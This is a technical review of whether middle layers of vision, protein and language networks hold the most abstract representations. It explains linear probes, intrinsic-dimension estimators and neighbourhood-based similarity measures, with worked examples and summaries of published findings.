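# Is intermediate-depth abstraction universal across vision, audio, protein and language networks?

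## What the claim says and how it is measured

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a protein sequence, into an output through many successive layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers representing the input, which researchers can record and study. The earliest lists stay close to the raw pixels or words, while the last are suited to the output the network was trained to produce, such as a guess at the next word. Many researchers have found that the lists in between are best for identifying high-level properties, such as the topic of a sentence, the object in a photograph or the family of a protein. This report calls that finding intermediate-depth abstraction.

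Whether intermediate-depth abstraction is universal is an open question. It could be a property of deep networks in general, or it could depend on how people train the network, what they try to read from it and how they measure success. The answer matters in practice because some classifiers that flag deception or misuse in language models take the model's activations as input, and their developers have to choose which layer to use.

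### Layers, blocks and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this report are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many models of images, speech and proteins. A transformer splits its input into tokens (word fragments, image patches, single amino acids) and gives each token a vector, which in a large language model is a list of several thousand numbers. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can include information from the vector for "river". A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

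Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so a running total passes up through the stack. This running total is the residual stream, a term that later papers trace to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the update rule in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) comes to this:

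h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

The vector h(ℓ) represents a token after block ℓ. The attention part computes a(ℓ) from h(ℓ−1), and the feed-forward part computes f(ℓ) from h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ). Both outputs are added to the token's vector, so h(ℓ) equals the starting vector plus every update through block ℓ. The vector has the same number of entries at every depth, which makes layers easy to compare, and anything an early block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

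An activation vector is any list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input. "Layer" is a less precise term, which most of this literature uses interchangeably with "block". *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and treats the residual stream at the block's exit as the standard place to read activations. The paper also covers readings from seven other places inside each block, and the choice of place matters.

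Relative depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers, so the 16th layer of 32 and the 24th of 48 are both at 0.5. Conventions vary slightly. Odonnat and colleagues count from zero and round down, so their "60 percent" in a 32-block model is the nineteenth block, or 0.59 by the definition above. Differences that small are not a reliable basis for conclusions.

Most methods need one vector per input, but a passage of twenty words produces at least twenty at every layer, so researchers must first choose how to reduce them to one. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token's vector. In an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it, only that vector can contain information about the whole passage. The common alternative is to average over all tokens. *A quantitative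 analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on DeepSeek-V3, a large language model developed in China, by checking how well the vectors for English sentences predicted those for their Italian translations. The comparison left out the final two tokens of every sentence, which were nearly always punctuation and would have made unrelated sentences look alike. Averages over many tokens gave the best match, and the last token alone did clearly worse, so it may miss much of the meaning even though it is a defensible choice.

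### Three claims under one name

The claim that abstraction happens in the middle of a network can mean any of three things. The readability claim is that simple classifiers do best on activations from middle layers. The geometry claim is that the cloud of activation vectors changes shape there. The resemblance claim is that separately trained networks are most alike there. Cheng and colleagues make a version of each in one paper. They report that language models pass through a high-dimensional phase in which activations become useful for other tasks and different models' activations predict one another. Because the three claims appear together, they are easy to mistake for a single finding.

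These measures are logically separate. Two networks could be most similar at a layer that encodes only simple properties such as sentence length, and the cloud of activations could change shape at a layer where no classifier does especially well. Cheng and colleagues describe the high-dimensional layers as the *first* from which transfer works tolerably well, which leaves open where it works best.

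"Universal" means something different for each claim. The readability claim is universal only if the best layer is in the interior for every training objective, kind of data and property being read. A single well-trained family of networks whose last layer performs best on ordinary tasks would refute that, and the claim would have to be narrowed to certain kinds of training.

For the claim to hold for geometry, every network would have to show the same landmark, such as a peak in dimensionality, at a similar relative depth, and that landmark would have to coincide with the same kind of content. Researchers already disagree about which landmark to use. Cheng and colleagues place the start of semantic processing at a peak in dimensionality, whereas Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, 2023) found the richest content in the valley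 after the peak.

Resemblance between networks is harder to establish, because any two networks that receive the same photographs will have something in common near the input. For the resemblance to be universal, any two networks would have to be most similar in their intermediate layers, and more similar there than shared inputs and chance would make them.

A much weaker statement, that some intermediate layer beats the last one, is often used in place of the readability claim. If the best layer in a 32-layer model is the 30th, the weak statement holds, but the best relative depth is 0.94, which is far from the middle. The weak statement can also easily hold by chance. If all 32 layers were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent noise, some layer other than the last would score highest 31 times in 32. Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem by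 calling the gain from the best layer an "oracle" gain, because finding that layer requires looking at the test results. By construction, this gain can never be negative. To support the readability claim, an experiment has to show scores that rise towards the middle and fall well before the end by more than the noise, preferably with the layer chosen on separate data.

### Linear probes

The standard way to measure readability is with a linear probe. A researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, runs labelled inputs through it, and trains a linear classifier on the activations from one layer. The probe computes Wh + b from the activation vector h, where only W and b are trained, and converts the result into a probability for each label. Its accuracy on new inputs measures how well a weighted sum of the layer's activations separates the labels. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve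 of accuracy against depth.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool under this name and compared it to putting thermometers at many points in a machine. They found no hump, which makes their results a useful corrective. They probed ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes, and had the probes predict those same classes. The error was 0.99 on raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. It fell throughout, apart from one small rise from 0.76 to 0.77. A second image classifier, Inception v3, showed the same pattern.

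The readability claim is therefore false if "universal" covers every deep network and every task. This is expected, because training a classifier directly optimizes its last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and the probes measured the separability of those same classes. Odonnat and colleagues point out that a last layer that suits a network built for one task may not suit a network trained on general data and then used for many tasks. Later work on mid-depth abstraction is mostly about these general networks, and the open question is how far the pattern extends among them.

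Alain and Bengio also explained why their probes got better with depth even though a layer cannot contain more information about the label than the layer before it. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output. The probes could still improve because a probe measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion far more easily in the picture.

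The distinction also applies when a curve falls. If probe accuracy drops between the middle and the end of a language model, the later blocks may have erased the property or rearranged it into a form that can no longer be recovered with a weighted sum, and the probe curve alone does not show which happened.

### What a probe score leaves open

A high probing score does not show that the network uses the property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method for this reason. A property might be readable at layer 15 even if no later block uses it. To show use, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Monitoring for misuse requires only a reliable signal, whether or not the network uses it, but a signal that merely accompanied misuse in the training examples can disappear when users do something new.

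Training may not account for all of the score. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent as the digits passed through the network's random layers, with most of the improvement at the first nonlinear step. A layer that looks rich in digit information may therefore just contain random features that happen to suit a linear classifier. A probing study is much more convincing when it includes an untrained copy of the network as a control.

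The number of features per layer also matters, because a probe with more inputs has more ways to fit the labels, including spurious ones. In Inception v3, some layers had about 4,000 features and others more than 400,000, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features. This favoured the small layers, and they conceded that they had found no simple, fair solution. Transformers largely avoid this problem because their residual stream has the same width at every layer.

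Probe performance depends on where in the block one probes. Odonnat and colleagues found that in image models, the activation inside the feed-forward network was the best place to probe in 64.8 percent of 270 model-dataset pairings. The block's output, where most people attach their probes, was best in only 5.9 percent. The feed-forward activation is generally wider than the residual stream, which may explain part of its advantage. Measuring the residual stream at each depth gives only one of several possible curves for the same network, and these curves need not peak at the same layer.

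The type of probe can also change the curve. Cheng and colleagues used small nonlinear networks to probe for linguistic properties and linear probes for sentiment and toxicity. A nonlinear probe can detect information that a linear one would miss, which tends to flatten the curve or make it rise at an earlier layer. Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes partly because fitting one is a convex problem with no suboptimal local minima, so differences between layers' results come from the layers rather than from chance in the fitting.

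Even relative depth can mislead. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately absurd network of 128 layers with a shortcut around the first half. It trained, but probing showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, so the processing started at the network's midpoint. Real transformers are far less lopsided, but relative depth still counts all blocks equally, even though some do more of the processing than others.

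### Intrinsic dimension

The geometry claim can be tested without labels. Collecting one activation vector for each of thousands of inputs gives a cloud of points in a space with as many axes as the vector has numbers. The cloud usually fills very little of that space. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed, locally, to describe it without losing much information. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three dimensions. In the language models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the vectors had 4,096 numbers and the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten.

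The most common estimator in this literature comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r1, and its second nearest, r2. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) rates it a top performer among methods that treat the data as locally flat.

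The reasoning is short. Suppose points have roughly constant density over the distance r2. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball of radius r2. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so the chance that the ratio r2/r1 exceeds some value μ is μ^(−d). On a line, half of all points have a ratio above 2. In ten dimensions about one in a thousand does. High dimension squeezes the ratios towards 1, and the amount of squeezing reveals d. The value of d that makes N observed ratios most likely is

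d = N / Σ log(r2/r1)

with natural logarithms. Take five points with ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.10 and 1.20. The logarithms are 0.0198, 0.0488, 0.0770, 0.0953 and 0.1823, which add up to 0.4232, and 5 / 0.4232 is about 11.8.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. The variance formula in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) puts the standard error at 58 percent of the true dimension when N = 5 and 1 percent when N = 10,000. The same paper gives an unbiased version of the estimator with N − 1 in the numerator, which lowers the estimate to 9.5. A cruder shortcut, which also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), divides log 2 by the logarithm of a single ratio. Using the middle ratio, 1.08, gives 9.0. Dropping the one large ratio from the original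 formula gives 16.6.

Outliers and noise can distort the estimate, and more data does not always fix this. Facco and colleagues recovered 2.01 for a Swiss roll (a rolled-up flat sheet, true dimension 2) and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges. But on a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers the estimate was 6.05, and it rose to 22.16 once they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios. Noise is a worse problem because the estimator uses only close neighbours, whose differences are then mostly noise. Denti and colleagues generated a spiral from a single random number, so its true dimension was 1, but when they jittered the points slightly the estimate was 2.99. Cheng and colleagues therefore used Denti's generalisation, which compares more distant neighbours, and looked for a range of distances over which the estimate stayed steady.

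When the true dimension is high, there are never enough points to fill the space evenly, so the estimate is best read as a lower bound. Valeriani and colleagues also found that averaging over tokens in an image classifier lowered the estimates but kept the shape of the curve over depth. The peaks and valleys of a dimension curve are therefore more reliable than its exact heights.

### Comparing two layers

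For the resemblance claim one has to compare two clouds that may not even have the same number of axes. The usual trick is to ignore coordinates and ask which inputs lie near which. Neighbourhood overlap is the simplest such measure. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in representation A and in representation B, count how many appear on both lists and divide by k. The average over all N inputs is the overlap:

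overlap = (1/N) Σ (shared neighbours of input i) / k

It is 1 when every point has the same k neighbours in both clouds, and close to 0 when the clouds are unrelated and k is much smaller than N.

Information imbalance, from Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, adds a direction. Find each input's nearest neighbour in A, and look up how that neighbour ranks by distance in B (1 for the nearest, 2 for the next, and so on). Then

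Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

If closeness in A guarantees closeness in B, the average rank is near 1 and Δ is near 0 for large N. If A is useless for predicting B, the average rank is N/2 and Δ is 1.

Five inputs are enough to see both measures at work. To keep the distances easy to check, let each representation be a single number.

| Input | Position in A | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Position in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
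|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | b | 1 | 2 | b | 1 |
| b | 1 | a | 1 | 0 | a | 1 |
| c | 10 | d | 1 | 17 | d | 1 |
| d | 11 | c | 1 | 15 | c | 1 |
| e | 14 | d | 2 | 8 | a | 4 |

With k = 1, four of the five inputs keep their nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 0.8. With k = 2 it is 0.7. Going from A to B, the average rank is 6/5 and Δ is 0.48, which is nearly perfect because Δ cannot fall below 0.4 with five points. Going from B to A, the average rank is 8/5 and Δ is 0.64. A predicts neighbours in B better than B predicts neighbours in A, because e's nearest neighbour in A is its second nearest in B, while e's nearest neighbour in B is its farthest point in A. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference.

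The direction of comparison matters because one network may represent everything another does and more. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of points in three dimensions, where distance in the full space predicts distance along x much better than distance along x predicts distance in the full space. Acevedo and colleagues ran a similar check with synthetic vectors and noisy copies. Of the four similarity measures they tried, only information imbalance identified the originals as more informative.

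The choice of measure can determine whether a researcher sees a pattern. Cheng and colleagues could not interpret the results when they tried neighbourhood overlap on their language models, while information imbalance and centred kernel alignment, another common similarity score, gave broadly similar results. Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues (2022), whose software package *DADApy* implements overlap, imbalance and the dimension estimators, say the choice of k makes little difference as long as k is much smaller than N, so tuning k is unlikely to fix a failed comparison.

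Neighbourhood overlap can also be measured against labels, by counting how many of an input's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), which introduced neighbourhood overlap, applied this measure to the image classifier ResNet-152. Overlap stayed close to zero up to layer 142, and then the ordering of neighbours by class changed abruptly. Alain and Bengio's linear probes on ResNet-50, a shallower relative, had improved steadily from the first block. Both results can be right, because a probe can use a few informative directions and give the rest zero weight, whereas distance counts every direction. Neighbours therefore sort by class only once class differences outweigh all other differences between two photographs.

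## One geometric profile in protein and image transformers

The idea that networks for very different data share one profile across depth goes back to Valeriani and colleagues, who took the same measurements on protein and image models in 2023. In both, the estimated dimension of the activations rose in the early layers and then fell, and high-level content was easiest to find where the fall ended.

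The protein models were three sizes of ESM-2, which learns by masked prediction, where the model predicts hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest. The image models were three sizes of Image GPT, which OpenAI released in 2020. It treats a picture as a row-by-row sequence of pixels and predicts each pixel from the ones before it. To keep the sequences manageable, OpenAI shrank the pictures to between 32 and 64 pixels a side and reduced the colours to a palette of 512. Neither family used labels in training.

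Valeriani and colleagues recorded the activations at each block and averaged them over amino acids or pixels, so that each protein or image became one point per layer. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension with the two-neighbour method of Facco and colleagues. They used 25,299 protein sequences from ProteinNet, a dataset for studying how sequence relates to structure, and 90,000 photographs from ImageNet, 300 from each of 300 classes.

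| Model | Parameters | Blocks | Numbers per vector | Peak dimension | Low point after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 12 | 480 | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | about 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 36 | 2,560 | about 32 | 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT | 76 million | 24 | 512 | about 25 | no clear minimum |
| Image GPT | 455 million | 36 | 1,024 | 28 | about 22 |
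| Image GPT | 1.4 billion | 48 | 1,536 | 32 | about 22 |

### The protein profile

In the protein models, the dimension peaks in the first third of the network, drops quickly to a plateau that covers more than half of the layers, and rises near the end towards its value at the input. The plateau value is 5 to 7 in all three models, although the largest model's vectors have more than five times as many components as the smallest's. An earlier estimate from direct comparisons of protein sequences, made without a neural network, was 6 to 12, so the plateau may reflect how much proteins really vary through evolution.

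The ordering of neighbours follows the same phases. Through the first 40 percent of the layers, each block replaces about half of a protein's nearest neighbours. On the plateau of the larger models, more than 90 percent stay the same from one block to the next.

Valeriani and colleagues used remote homology to find out where biological content appears. Remote homologs are proteins that share an ancestor and still have similar structures, but whose amino-acid sequences have become very different. Matching sequences will not find such relatives, which makes them a good test of abstraction. The SCOPe database sorts proteins into families of close relatives and broader superfamilies. For 10,256 proteins from 288 superfamilies, the researchers counted how many of each protein's ten nearest neighbours came from its own superfamily, leaving out members of its own family. The share was close to zero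 at the input, rose during the dimension peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to about 0.4 in the last layer.

That drop is far larger than noise could produce. But the curve has a plateau across more than half of the network, where all layers do about equally well, and only layers at the beginning and end do badly. The practical gain can also be much smaller than the halving suggests. In ProtT5, another protein model, searching for each protein's nearest relative in a plateau layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6 percent.

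Other properties of the same models peak at other depths. In *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025) treated each protein's sequence of vectors as a curve in space instead of averaging the vectors. Across 1,377 proteins from SCOPe, they too found that dimension expands early and contracts later, especially in the larger ESM-2 models. They also tested whether amino acids that are close together in the folded protein are close together in the model's activations, and the match tended to be best shortly before the last layer. The best ESM-2 layer for finding a protein's distant relatives is therefore probably different from the best layer for studying how one protein folds. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) likewise reports that the trend over depth differs between tasks.

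### The image profile

Compression is much weaker in the image models. The estimate falls from its early peak to about 22 at a relative depth of 0.3 to 0.4. It then rises to a second, lower peak in the medium and large models, while the smallest model has only one peak.

Valeriani and colleagues measured content here as neighbourhood overlap with the class labels, using 30 neighbours per photograph. The overlap peaked at a relative depth of about 0.4 in all three models, reaching 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 from smallest to largest. Random neighbours would give an overlap of about 0.003, so even the smallest model had learned something about objects from predicting pixels. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, used the same measure on ResNet-152, an image classifier trained with labels, also with 300 classes of 300 photographs. The overlap there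 was much higher, reaching 0.72 near the output.

In the smallest Image GPT, class overlap peaks at the same relative depth as in the larger models, but the dimension curve has no second rise and so no valley at that depth. This complicates the geometric account, because content can evidently peak at mid-depth without the full geometric profile.

The two measures are also less independent than they look, because both the dimension estimate and the overlap use distances to nearest neighbours. In high dimensions, a few points become "hubs" that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. In the layer of ResNet-152 with the highest dimension, Doimo found one image among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. Such hubs crowd out images of the right class, so some of the link between low dimension and high overlap may come from the measuring method.

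Linear probes, which do not depend on neighbour lists, give much the same result for Image GPT. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues had already probed the large model on three sets of labelled photographs. On all three, accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then declined. On CIFAR-10, the best layer reached 96.3 percent, and accuracy was 2.4 percent lower at the final layer. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Image GPT*, describes feature quality as "sharply increasing, then mildly decreasing" with depth. An application that could tolerate a small loss of accuracy could therefore have used the final layer.

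When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network as a classifier, attaching the output to the best mid-depth layer made training faster, but attaching it to the last layer gave better final results. The later blocks were useful once training could change them, so the mid-depth peak applies to frozen networks.

### How the profile forms during training

Checkpoints saved during training show that the peak in the early layers forms first. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, it was present after 10,000 of 500,000 training steps, when the rest of the curve still looked like that of an untrained network. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the plateau dropped substantially and the dimension of the last layers rose towards that of the input. Later training changed the curve only slightly.

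The large Image GPT started with a flat curve and it too formed the early peak first, but its valley formed differently. After 260,000 of a million training steps, Doimo measured a dimension of 25 at block 23 of 48 and 24.3 at block 41, so the middle was not yet a minimum. By the end of training, block 23 had fallen only to 24.2, while block 41 had risen to 28. The valley therefore came mostly from expansion in the later layers and only slightly from compression in the middle. Calling both the protein plateau and the image valley "compression" hides this difference.

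Valeriani and colleagues link the compression to the emergence of high-level content, but their training curves show only dimension. Measuring class overlap in the same saved copies would be a good test of that link. If Image GPT's overlap already peaked in the middle layers at 260,000 steps, before the valley formed, the valley could not be what makes those layers informative.

### Transformers as autoencoders

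An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. This layer is too small to store everything, so it keeps a summary, which the second half of the network decodes. OpenAI compared Image GPT's probe curve to such a network in 2020, and Chen and colleagues suggested that the model first gathers context into a general picture of the image, then uses it to predict the next pixel.

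Valeriani and colleagues extended this reading to proteins and added a phase at the start. They propose that the model first expands the data into many dimensions, much as older statistical methods add nonlinear combinations of features to make patterns easier to separate. It then compresses the data into an abstract summary, which it decodes into amino acids or pixels. The large Image GPT fits this account best, since its dimension curve and class overlap are both nearly symmetric about the middle of the network.

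The comparison is loose. No layer of these transformers is narrower than the others, and the late blocks can use only what the middle blocks pass on. Predicting a pixel well requires the values of nearby pixels, so the vectors of individual pixels must still carry that detail at mid-depth. Averaging over the whole image smooths the detail out, so the averages can have a low dimension even if the image itself is compressed very little.

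Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, challenge the expansion phase with a proof that intrinsic dimension, strictly defined, cannot increase from one layer to the next. The proof assumes only that each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, which they argue is true of almost all architectures. Such a layer can flatten or fold a sheet, but it cannot turn it into a solid block. They conclude that the rising curves in this literature do not track true dimension, even in relative terms.

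This objection is weaker against averaged activations. At the input, the average vector for a protein reflects little more than the proportions of its 20 amino acids. Attention then moves information about the order of the amino acids into each vector, and so into the average. The averages can therefore gain dimensions even though the full set of vectors cannot. The proof does rule out the network creating variation that the input lacked.

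### Depth or reconstruction?

Valeriani and colleagues varied the kind of data and kept almost everything else fixed. The protein and image models are both stacks of similar transformer blocks, and both learn to restore missing parts of their input. Their agreement is good evidence that the profile does not depend on whether the data are proteins or images, but the training objective alone could explain the late decline, so it is poor evidence that any deep network would have the same profile. A model that has to output individual pixels or amino acids must return to those details in its last layers. Four other protein models showed the same three phases, but they also learn by restoring hidden or corrupted amino acids.

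The profile ends differently in image classifiers, which do not have to reconstruct their input. Doimo found that in ResNet-152 the intrinsic dimension rises early and then falls until the output, and that class overlap is highest near the output. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in four other pretrained image networks. These networks thus expand and compress their representations without reconstructing the input, but they have no decoding phase, and their richest layer is at the end.

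ResNet-152 is not a transformer, so architecture could explain some of the contrast. Doimo also examined the Vision Transformer, which learns from labels, and found that clusters of similar images emerge more gradually and are already present in the middle layers. Architecture may therefore affect the depth at which content appears. However, this model is still trained to separate the classes at its output, so its objective would not favour losing that separation in the late layers.

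Both groups of image models fit a narrower claim, that content is richest after the dimension has fallen from its early peak, and that the objective determines whether this happens in the middle or at the end. This has some numerical support, since the dimension in Image GPT's valley is about 22, within the range of 13 to 24 that earlier work found at the output of image classifiers.

### Choosing a layer without labels

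Valeriani and colleagues turned their finding into a practical rule. The rule is to run unlabelled inputs through the model, estimate the dimension at every layer, and choose the layer where the dimension reaches a relative minimum after the first peak. This would be valuable in fields such as biology, where labels are scarce and expensive.

The rule is easy to apply to ESM-2, because almost any point on the long plateau satisfies it. It is harder to apply to Image GPT. The smallest model has no valley, and the largest has one so shallow that its position depends on the details of the measurement. It is about 0.4 of the way through the network in the 2023 paper, but nearer 0.5 in Doimo's thesis, which used a related estimator on a selection of blocks.

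Language models complicate the rule further. In a preliminary test on Meta's Llama 2 70B, Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks and two valleys. Sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first valley, at a relative depth of 0.3, which agrees with the rule if the user knows to pick that valley. But the test covered only one property on one dataset, and the researchers could not yet explain the more complex curve after the second peak.

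Later results make the rule hard to recommend in general. Cheng and colleagues found that linguistic content becomes readable around the dimension peak, and Wang, Cao and colleagues (*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, 2026) got good results detecting false answers by choosing an early peak. Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (*LAYERSCOPE*, 2026) tested a cruder version of the rule, which picks the layer with the lowest dimension anywhere in the network, on seven video and multimodal models. On average, it did worse than using the last layer.

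## Language models: where linguistic content is easiest to read

Valeriani and colleagues found the richest content of protein and image models in the valley after the dimension peak. In language models, linguistic content becomes readable earlier, during the peak. Cheng and colleagues found this in five models from different families: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B. All five are autoregressive transformers with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so differences between their curves cannot come from the number of layers or the size of the vectors. The inputs were 50,000 snippets each from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, books and research papers. Each snippet was 20 tokens long (here, words and punctuation marks), and many broke off mid-sentence.

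### The dimension peak and what becomes readable there

In four of the models, the dimension starts rising at about layer 6 or 7 and has mostly fallen again by layer 20, so the peak lies between relative depths of roughly 0.2 and 0.6. OPT's peak is narrower and later, from layer 17 to layer 23 (0.53 to 0.72). All five models have a second peak near the end, which is usually lower but in OLMo is as high as the first. Smaller and larger versions of Pythia had the same profile, and passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT.

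Two comparisons suggest that the peak reflects something the models have learned about language. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and sense, and found that the dimension stayed low at every layer. If the dimension reflected only variety in the input, it should have gone up, because shuffled text is more varied than real text. They also measured Pythia at several points during training. The untrained network had no peak, and the peak grew taller and sharper as training went on.

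Schulte and Rügamer's proof does not rule out this rise in dimension across layers, because the proof applies to all of a layer's activations together, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured only the last token's vector. That vector gains information about the other 19 tokens through attention.

To find out what the peak layers contain, the researchers trained small nonlinear probes on three tests of grammar and meaning. The probes had to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had changed places, a random word had replaced a noun or verb, or two clauses were in the wrong order. Accuracy generally reached its maximum within the peak. With scrambled labels the probes performed at chance, so they were not just memorising. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments also levelled off within the peak.

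Simpler properties became harder to read. Probes for sentence length became sharply less accurate from the start of the peak, or shortly before it. Probes for which words a sentence contains became less accurate after the first few layers but partly recovered after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a particular word.

In most of these models, the match between the dimension peak and the probe results is weak evidence, because the peak covers about 14 of 32 layers and the results could easily fall within it by chance. OPT is a better test because its peak starts about ten layers later than in the other models, and the change in content shifts with it. Probes for grammar and meaning reach their ceiling later in OPT, and sentence length stays readable until the peak begins.

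In these curves, once probe accuracy for grammar, meaning, sentiment and toxicity reaches its ceiling, it stays roughly constant up to the last layer. The probes therefore show that this content first becomes readable in the early-to-middle layers, but not that it is most readable there.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models that predict text better tend to reach the peak earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. The correlation is based on 15 points (five models, each tested on three corpora), and OPT's unusually late peak may account for much of it.

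Brain recordings offer some outside evidence that the peak is meaningful. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used each layer of four language models to predict brain scans of three people who had listened to 20 hours of podcasts. Layers with higher dimension gave better predictions, with average correlations across layers of 0.85 to 0.96. Any two curves that rise and fall over the same layers will correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger evidence is that Pythia's dimension peak moved during training and settled at layer 13, the layer that best predicted the scans.

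### Peak or valley?

Cheng and colleagues disagree with Valeriani and colleagues partly because they looked for the first layers where probes work, while Valeriani and colleagues looked for the layers where content is richest. In the protein models, the share of related neighbours was already rising during the peak and levelled off in the valley. In the language models, probes performed best during the peak and still worked in the valley. Both results fit the idea that content builds up during the peak and remains available afterwards.

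The language probes most likely reached their ceiling so early because they were trained. A trained probe can ignore irrelevant directions, unlike a search for nearest neighbours. At the peak, vectors vary in many directions, so two favourable film reviews may lie far apart because they differ in subject, tense or final word. As the dimension falls, fewer of these differences remain and sentiment has more influence on distance. In the same network, a trained probe could therefore find sentiment at the peak while a count of neighbours found it in the valley.

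The choice between the last token and an average could also matter. An average over all tokens includes every word of the passage from the first layer, whereas the last token's vector receives information about earlier words only through attention. Part of the early rise in Cheng and colleagues' curves may reflect this build-up of context, which has no direct counterpart in averaged vectors. If so, the peaks in the two studies do not reflect quite the same thing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these two differences in method, averaging and the use of nearest neighbours, may explain part of the contrast.

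The training objective is a weaker candidate explanation. Image GPT is autoregressive, like the five language models, yet its content is richest in the valley. The choice of task cannot explain everything either, because both groups tested sentiment. In Valeriani and colleagues' preliminary test on Llama 2 70B, sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours in the first valley, while the performance of Cheng and colleagues' sentiment probes levelled off within the peak. Those two tests differ in model, data and method, so they cannot identify the cause. A better experiment would test both kinds of vector with both kinds of probe in one language model. If the type of probe is the cause, the performance of trained probes should level off at the peak and nearest neighbours should do best in the valley, with either kind of vector.

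### Do middle layers beat the last one?

Cheng and colleagues' flat curves give no reason to prefer a middle layer over the last, but Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that some intermediate layer did better than the last on nearly all of 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, and the benchmark tests how useful embeddings are for tasks such as classifying customer requests, grouping scientific papers by subject, finding duplicate questions and judging how close two sentences are in meaning. The average gain over the last layer ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

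The pattern held across quite different architectures. The transformers included Pythia and Llama 3, which are autoregressive, and BERT, an older model that learned by masked prediction. The researchers also tested Mamba, a state-space model. It has no attention and instead carries a running state from token to token. In its simplest form, the state after token t is

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

where x(t) is the current token's vector and A and B are matrices of learned weights. Since Mamba showed the same advantage for intermediate layers, the advantage does not depend on attention.

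An earlier paper by the same group gives a better idea of the typical size of the gain. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, reported average scores for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B (a transformer adapted for embeddings) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 2.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8 | 53.3 | 3.5 |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9 | 50.9 | 4.0 |

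The paper also reports that the best layer was not the last in 96.6 percent of tasks for Pythia and in all tasks for the other two models. These counts are much weaker evidence than the average gains, because if Pythia 410M's 24 layers were all equally good, a layer other than the last would still be best in 95.8 percent of tasks by chance. But the average gains are oracle gains too.

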